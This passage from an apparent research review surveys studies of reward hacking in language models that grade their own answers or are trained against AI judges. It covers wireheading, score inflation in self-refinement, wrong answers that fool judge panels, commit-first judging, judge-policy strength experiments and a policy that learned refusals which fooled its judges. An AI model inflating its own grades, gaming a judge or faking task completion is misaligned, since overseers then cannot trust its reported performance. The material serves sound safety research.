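Some of the evidence came from people. Three annotators from the research team, unaware of which model had written which answer, compared each model with a baseline on 50 prompts, and the later models won more often. Most of the improvement in judging came from the grading examples, which raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 percent of pairs in M1. Agreement then rose to 81.7 percent in M3. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later extended the approach to grading individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

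### When the policy writes its own reward

In self-rewarding training, the model grades its answers in a separate step, and DPO trains it only on the answers. To earn a higher grade, it still has to write an answer that its grading prompt favours. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed that requirement by training the model on the grade as well. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

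The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles under three conditions. In the first, an external score was the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade was the reward.

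When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20. The self-grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the self-grade determined the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't. The 0.55 gap may partly reflect the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and gives even good summaries well under 1. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered 75 percent of the problems correctly, so a policy can learn both to solve problems and to inflate its grades.

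Africa and Ting also prove that grade inflation is the best strategy under simple conditions. If the policy can always give itself a grade of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1 on average, then inflating the grade earns at least 1 − r more. The policy needs very little exploration to discover this because it already writes high grades often.

### Hacking without training

A policy can exploit its own judgement even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise college application essays using its own feedback. One copy, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another, the author, rewrote it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles. Three human graders per essay scored the original and every revision using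 the same rubric.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the human and the judge scores kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after the first revision or declined.

The judge's scores depended on whether it saw the earlier rounds. The researchers also gave each essay to an "offline" copy of the judge that saw none of the preceding dialogue. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the same model could grade the essays reasonably well in isolation. They then varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw one round or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three,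 the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length, though each setting had only 23 essays.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human graders thought its later revisions were improving. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, but they compared only two models.

A search over prompts can produce the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which one model rewrote another's instructions to improve its score from an AI judge. All three models came from the same family. The rewriting model added stock phrases to every explanation, and the judge rewarded them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no better at finding defects in contracts.

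### Self-grading against a hidden answer key

Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so people can disagree about the size of the gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used GSM8K arithmetic problems and hid the answer key from the model during training.

In the main experiment, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B for two rounds in a loop that Zhou calls self-play. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged all of them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. The gold standard was whether the model's final answer exactly matched the answer key, checked for each of the 1,319 test questions.

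Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent during training, while true accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. The judge was already far too lenient at the start, when its pass rate exceeded true accuracy by 51 percentage points, and training widened the gap to 74 points. In a smaller test with five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 90 percent and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

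After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors, so the policy had not simply learned to write longer answers. Zhou also ran a control with the same algorithm and data, in which true correctness determined the preferred answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1, so the judge's errors caused the inflation, rather than DPO itself. The control also shows that the policy could gain little real accuracy from this training, even with perfect rewards.

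That is partly a result of the design. Zhou turned off the policy's extended reasoning and required it to return only a small structured record with its answer and a brief trace, which lowered its accuracy on problems it could otherwise solve. When the Qwen3 policies could reason step by step, they started at 76 to 88 percent accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy started at 89 percent, and the judge's pass rate ended 4 points below the policy's true accuracy.

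Zhou argues that the handicap imitates a policy working at the limit of its ability. A programming test supports this because the policy could reason freely in it. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and Zhou used best-of-n selection with the same model as the judge. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points. The share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent, so almost all the extra score from wider exploration came from the judge's mistakes.

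The effect was less consistent with other models. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether the policy found the weakness within two rounds depended partly on chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen3-4B, probably because it initially accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers.

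### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou next tested whether the trained policy had learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge or to write answers that would fool others as well, by having other models judge its answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
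| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Every judge became easier to fool, including the two from other families, which the policy had never trained against. The increase was only 9 points for Llama, so the judges did not share the weakness equally. But Llama also became more likely to reject correct answers, and by the end it accepted correct answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones.

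### How far the score can exceed the truth

The size of the gap follows from three quantities. Let EM, for exact match, be the policy's true accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p is the share of answers that are correct and accepted plus the share that are wrong and accepted:

p = EM · (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) · FPR

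Subtracting EM from both sides gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = p − EM = (1 − EM) · FPR − EM · FNR

Suppose a policy answers 200 of 1,000 problems correctly, and its judge accepts 90 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of correct ones. The judge accepts 720 wrong answers and 190 correct ones, so the pass rate is 91 percent, a gap of 71 points over the policy's true accuracy. If the policy instead answers 900 correctly, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers and 855 correct ones, and the gap falls to 4.5 points even though the judge is no better. At 95 percent accuracy, the gap would be slightly negative, because the judge would reject more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

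This explains most of the difference between Zhou's settings. In one run with step-by-step reasoning, the judge still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers after training, but the policy gave few wrong answers. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound.

Since FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − EM, which is 80 points when accuracy is 20 percent. If accuracy is measured at the same moment as the gap, this bound is true by arithmetic, because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. It can be falsified only when a developer uses the accuracy from before training, and it then depends on training not making the policy less accurate.

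To warn of hacking before training starts, Zhou multiplies the judge's initial FPR by 1 − EM, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Apart from the number of answers per step, this score equals the exposure of Lyu and colleagues summed over every kind of wrong answer. Zhou reports that the score ranks settings by how badly they were hacked. It does separate the low-accuracy settings from the high-accuracy ones, but it doesn't correctly rank the four sizes of Qwen3 that Zhou tested. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, about 0.30, but the second-largest gap after training, 62 points. Because the score adds up all accepted wrong answers, it doesn't distinguish one exploit that the policy can repeat from many scattered errors that it can't.

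### Why requiring agreement fails

Accepting an answer only if several judges agreed did not close the gap in Zhou's test. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers, hardly fewer than its strictest member did alone. The panel would have accepted 47 percent if the judges' errors had been independent.

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Zhou assumes that the judges all respond to one shared signal, how plausible the answer looks, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, and that their verdicts are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, a panel that requires unanimity accepts at least as many wrong answers as it would if the judges were fully independent.

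Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50 percent. Three fully independent judges with that rate would all accept 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, of wrong answers, but these three all accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5 percent. If training then makes all the policy's wrong answers look plausible, all three accept 0.9³, or 72.9 percent.

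A panel that decides by majority vote or by averaging is nearly certain to accept a wrong answer when every judge on it is nearly certain to accept that answer. Zhou proves that this is true of any rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the judges all rely on a single shared signal. A panel that requires unanimous approval can still catch wrong answers if one judge rejects some plausible answers for another reason, such as having solved the problem itself. The proof also doesn't rule out that very large panels could work. If no judge accepted more than 90 percent of plausible wrong answers, and the judges' remaining errors were independent, a panel of 20 would unanimously accept only about 12 percent of those answers.

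In practice, judges' errors overlap too much for this to work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

or about 2.2 for nine judges. Even with unlimited judges, it could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Another study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both studies used ordinary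 test items. A policy in training can do worse damage by seeking out the answers on which the judges fail together.

Zhou also tested this directly by using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. A Qwen3-14B judge that was not used in training accepted 85 percent of wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

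### Making the judge answer first

When told to solve the problem itself before scoring the candidate answer, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers in a test on 128 questions. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent when the judge had to write down its own answer in a fixed form before comparing, and the candidate was accepted only if the two matched. The candidate was visible in the prompt throughout. Withholding it until the judge had answered gave about the same false-positive rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

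A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of them when acting as the judge, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7 percent. The judge that accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers can't have been working independently, whatever its instructions were. Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate answer biased, or anchored, its verdict. However, only the second prompt requires a match for acceptance, so comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of committing to an answer first.

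Wahi reports that the order of reasons and score had a smaller effect on a judge of code quality. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric did not improve its agreement with reference scores. Requiring it to give its reasons before the score, with the same rubric, raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, though another model had produced most of the reference scores.

Zhou then used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy stopped learning to deceive the judge, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed essentially flat.

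The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and Zhou's main experiment made that unusually easy. The same model was right 93 percent of the time as the judge and about 20 percent as the policy, because only the policy's reasoning had been suppressed. A developer who used the same model as policy and judge would have no such advantage when training it at the real limit of its ability. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. Debate, in which another model argues against the answer, is a different approach to such cases.

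Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy on four small programming tasks with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, with the two best seeding the next round. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, using a standard prompt from a popular evaluation toolkit. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two tasks were too easy for any gap to appear. The other two gave opposite results:

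| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Judge commits first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading lengths of time from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The standard judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault matched it. At the end of one run, every score was near the maximum, but the programs passed about two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly as many as the judge's own solution.

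Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve each task a few times beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 never solved the second task in three attempts, which correctly predicted the failure. It solved the first task only once in three attempts, so the perfect result there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the first task every time, and under the standard prompt only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. The judge's ability to do the particular task is what matters, and a generally stronger model may not be the better choice.

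Few developers seem to use the remedy. Gozel examined 24 relevant default judge prompts in eight evaluation toolkits and found none that made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while looking at the candidate answer, which had failed in Zhou's test. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so may have an interest in the result, but has published the run records and the tests.

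### Late collapse and a few true answers

Training on its own grades can also make a policy much better at its task before it starts to exploit those grades. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. After each answer, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching a policy trained with the answer key. Gains have also been reported for RLSR, a 2025 method that lets a model set its own reward.

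Zhou's policy made no such progress on the same set of problems, probably because it could not reason at length. Rentschler and Roberts's policy could reason at length, and the base model had plenty of room to improve, so the policy could earn reward by answering correctly. Similarly, Wu and Tang's models returned to cheating sooner when fewer honest solutions could earn reward.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem, repeating the final answer many times or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the judge's approval to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

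The collapse exposes the weak point in Zhou's bound, which loosens as accuracy falls. A developer who measured 90 percent accuracy midway through training would have calculated that the judge's score could exceed the true score by at most 10 points, but that limit would have stopped applying once accuracy dropped.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two unrelated judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so self-grading was not the only cause of the collapse. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as a judge that changed with the policy. Averaging the verdicts of four models, including the policy itself, smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found formulas that most of the four endorsed, as expected from Zhou's argument about panels.

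Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable through the extended training by including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10 percent of the training problems. With 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may also help, because the logarithm of the judge's "Yes" probability penalizes confident rejections heavily. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1, while 0.001 gives −6.9. A response formula that usually earns a high reward could therefore lose much of its advantage on the few problems where the judge's prompt contains the answer. The experiment covered only one small model on easy mathematics, so the 1 percent figure may not carry over to other tasks.

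Some recent systems keep a true reward on every problem and use self-grading only as a supplement. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, rewards correct final answers and has the model compare its own lines of reasoning to separate answers that would otherwise earn the same reward. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents mainly on whether they complete a task, and gives a small weight to the agent's own criticism of its individual steps. The accuracy of this criticism, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent over the first 50 training steps. *S3Gym* (2026) instead checked agents' grades of their own work against rewards from the environment and found them only partly reliable, especially when success depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy.

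## Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

When a model grades its own answers, the policy and the judge start out about equally capable. A developer who uses a separate judge can choose a stronger one, and there are two accounts of why that might help. In the judge account, how soon and how badly a policy fools the judge depends on the judge's own ability. In the gap account, it depends on how far the judge is ahead of or behind the policy. The difference matters to a developer who keeps one judge while training better and better policies, because under the gap account each new policy can fool that judge more easily.

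In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give a version of the gap account, writing that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) similarly model the chance of successful oversight as depending on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees.

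Most experiments can't separate the two accounts. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge sped up hacking, but this also left the judge further behind the policy, so the result fits both accounts. Changing only the policy alters this gap, but it also alters how often the policy can earn reward legitimately, which affects hacking too. Researchers therefore need to test several policies with each of several judges and compare combinations with similar gaps but different judges.

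### Two policies and eight judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) ran such an experiment on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. Before training against a judge, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 test problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

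Wang trained both policies against four of the judges and one policy against each of the other four, with two to four runs for each of the 12 combinations. Training used GRPO with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty, and lasted 150 to 250 steps.

The judges were not equally lenient at the start, so Wang measured how much worse each one became. For each combination, Wang set the score needed for acceptance so that the judge initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers. If FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at that point and FPR is the rate later in training, the fooled fraction is

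h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction h is 0 at the start and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. If the judge's false-positive rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, h is 0.5. The onset is the first step at which h reaches a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the judge scores a correct answer from the starting policy above a wrong one.

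| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset, h = 0.3 | Onset, h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 21 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
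| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |

The onsets are averages over runs. The figure of 192 is a statistical estimate, because only one of the four runs reached the threshold.

Policies fooled every judge to some extent, but they fooled the better judges less. The rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, much as larger reward models withstood more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

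Size was a poor guide across model families. Against the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). *HARVE* (2026) found a similar inconsistency among eight reward models in a static test, where one with 20 billion parameters did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion in most categories of attack. AUC was a better guide than size but still unreliable. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, yet the policy fooled the Qwen judge sooner and more deeply.

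### Testing the gap

To compare judge and policy on one scale, Wang converted AUC and the policy's accuracy to log-odds and subtracted:

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A larger value means that the judge is further ahead, so the gap account predicts later and shallower hacking.

Wang chose two comparisons to test this prediction before running any experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In the first, the smaller policy with that judge has a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 1.49, so the 3-billion-parameter judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other policy, or 3.5 times sooner. At the lower threshold it was 2.6 times sooner, which is the more reliable figure because 0.5 lies just above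 the larger judge's plateau. In the second comparison, the combination with the larger gap (1.76 against 0.99) also reached 0.5 sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

These results count against the gap account, but they don't establish the judge account. In both comparisons, the policy that hacked sooner was also worse at arithmetic. It had less reward to gain from solving problems, which may have led it to hack sooner regardless of the judge.

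If the gap between policy and judge determines how soon the judge is fooled, a larger policy should fool the same judge sooner. At the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy took longer to fool the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama judges and about as long as the smaller one to fool the other two. At 0.5, it fooled the largest Qwen judge sooner, but Wang gives this result little weight because the threshold is so close to the plateau. Policy size also made little difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

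Still, 12 combinations are too few to distinguish the accounts statistically. The plateau's correlation with the gap was only −0.30, compared with −0.69 for AUC, but the interval for the difference just reaches zero. Neither AUC nor the gap had a correlation with onset clearly different from zero. The two measures also overlap heavily, because the gap is calculated from AUC and, with only two policies, differs from it by one of two constants.

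The experiment also barely covers the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues, where the policy is stronger than the judge. Only Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many of the problems as the policy did (58.5 versus 61 percent). The policy fooled it about as early and as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. This comparison gives no evidence of a gap effect, but one would have been hard to detect because both plateaus were close to 1 and the judges came from different model generations. No judge had more than 8 billion parameters, none reasoned before giving its verdict, and all the problems were simple arithmetic. Nobody has yet run the crossed design with frontier models.

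### Ordinary mistakes

The policies did not fool these judges with braces or empty openers. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added the three counts and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the hardest to fool, gave this answer 0.82 out of 1.

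Wang read 220 such accepted answers, 20 from each of 11 combinations. In 127, the policy had set up the problem wrongly, for example by leaving out a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the policy had misread a quantity in the question. A few were correct answers that the automatic answer checker had misread. The accepted wrong answers were mostly shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies were not exploiting a bias toward longer answers.

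The policies needed little exploration to find these errors. On one problem, whose correct answer is 12,000, the smaller policy wrote two wrong solutions before training, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one of them. By step 22, the policy had produced another short, fluent and wrong solution, which the judge scored about twice as high. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, fluent wrong solutions have a very high propensity, so even a modest false-positive rate gives them a large exposure.

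This may also explain why AUC was useful here, even though Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was the one that failed. AUC is measured on ordinary answers, which contain many plausible mistakes but very rarely a string like "{". Wang therefore limits the AUC result to general-purpose models used as judges without further training.

### A control with true rewards

None of the 12 combinations raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent with OLMo-2 1B as the judge, which by then accepted nearly all of its answers.

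To test whether the judges had limited learning, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges had held back its learning. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero, so its lack of progress may have come from the short training run rather than from the judge.

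A developer watching only the training samples could have missed the problem. Against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's random samples rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy always chose the most probable next token, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Training had mainly made the random samples more like the answers that were already most likely under the policy. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so a rise in sampled accuracy is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

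### A blind test of predictors

Wang also looked for a measurement that could predict the plateau before training, and compared eight candidates on the first eight combinations. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which describes how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. The absolute rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95 for the calibration slope and 0.76 for AUC.

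A predictor chosen from a list after the results are known will tend to look good. Wang therefore fixed the formula before testing it on three new judges: Llama 3.1 8B and the two OLMo models. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. The slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, about twice that of AUC. The slope had mostly measured the scale of a judge's raw scores, which differs between families. However, the test doesn't show that AUC is the better predictor, because a random ordering of three judges would be correct one time in six.

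### Evidence from other tasks

Neither the judge's general ability nor the gap can explain why only one of the four RLSR runs succeeded, although the experiments seem at first to favour the judge account. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the same model judged the answers. All four runs used the same policy and judge models but gave the judge different prompts. Under three of the prompts, the policy learned to exploit the judge with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved about as much as one trained with a formal checker.

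Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, on problems from the MIT Integration Bee. GPT-4o was the weaker solver, scoring 42 percent on these problems against the Qwen model's initial 50 percent. The Qwen model rose to 67 percent and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. They report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation and was less sensitive to its prompt than the Qwen judges were.

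This is a counterexample to a simple gap account that defines the gap as the difference in problem-solving scores. But an integral is much easier to check than to find, since one can differentiate the answer, so GPT-4o may have been a better checker than one would expect from its score. The comparison with the small judges is also loose, because the policy, the judge and the task all differed from those in the Countdown runs, and Simonds and colleagues describe GPT-4o's resistance without measuring it. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on integration problems when it judged itself, reaching 43 percent, so the task may have mattered as much as the judge.

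In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. They used the judges to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, applying DPO to fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It produced Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison.

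With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the average rating of each run's five best checkpoints rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Both accounts predict this, because enlarging the judge raises both its ability and its lead over the policy.

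The best evidence for the gap account comes from runs in which Raychev and colleagues varied the size of the policy. With a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. A stronger policy may therefore stop improving against a given judge sooner. But the largest policy also had the highest peak, and it kept improving until step 450 against a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict. Each result comes from a single run.

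Here too, a judge that was more accurate before training did not always produce a better policy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the verdict-only judges on human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3 percent accuracy.

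The gold standard may have favoured the verdict-only judges because it was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. A much larger Qwen3 model preferred the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of the highly rated runs, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line.

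## Judges that reason before scoring

In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate but usually trained worse story writers. In another study, reasoning judges seemed to train better policies, but when the researchers read the policies' outputs, they found that one had learned to refuse its tasks in a way that fooled the judge it trained against, the gold standard and the judge of a public benchmark.

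### Imitating a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues used one fixed model as the gold standard for answer quality and trained smaller judges on its scores, as Gao and colleagues had done in 2022. The gold-standard model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to everyday instructions from 0 to 9.

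The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to write out an assessment before scoring. The researchers first fine-tuned the reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation), then used GRPO to reward them for reproducing gpt-oss-120b's scores. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict.

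Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At regular intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's answers to test instructions. The judges' prompt contained defences because the policies in preliminary experiments had tried to manipulate the judges. The prompt marked where the candidate answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat any answer written to extract a high score as very poor.

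The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell steeply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent the hacking.

Two further remedies also failed. The researchers tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. The policy hacked the judge at every setting. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to the judge. The judge then agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often, but the policies still hacked it.

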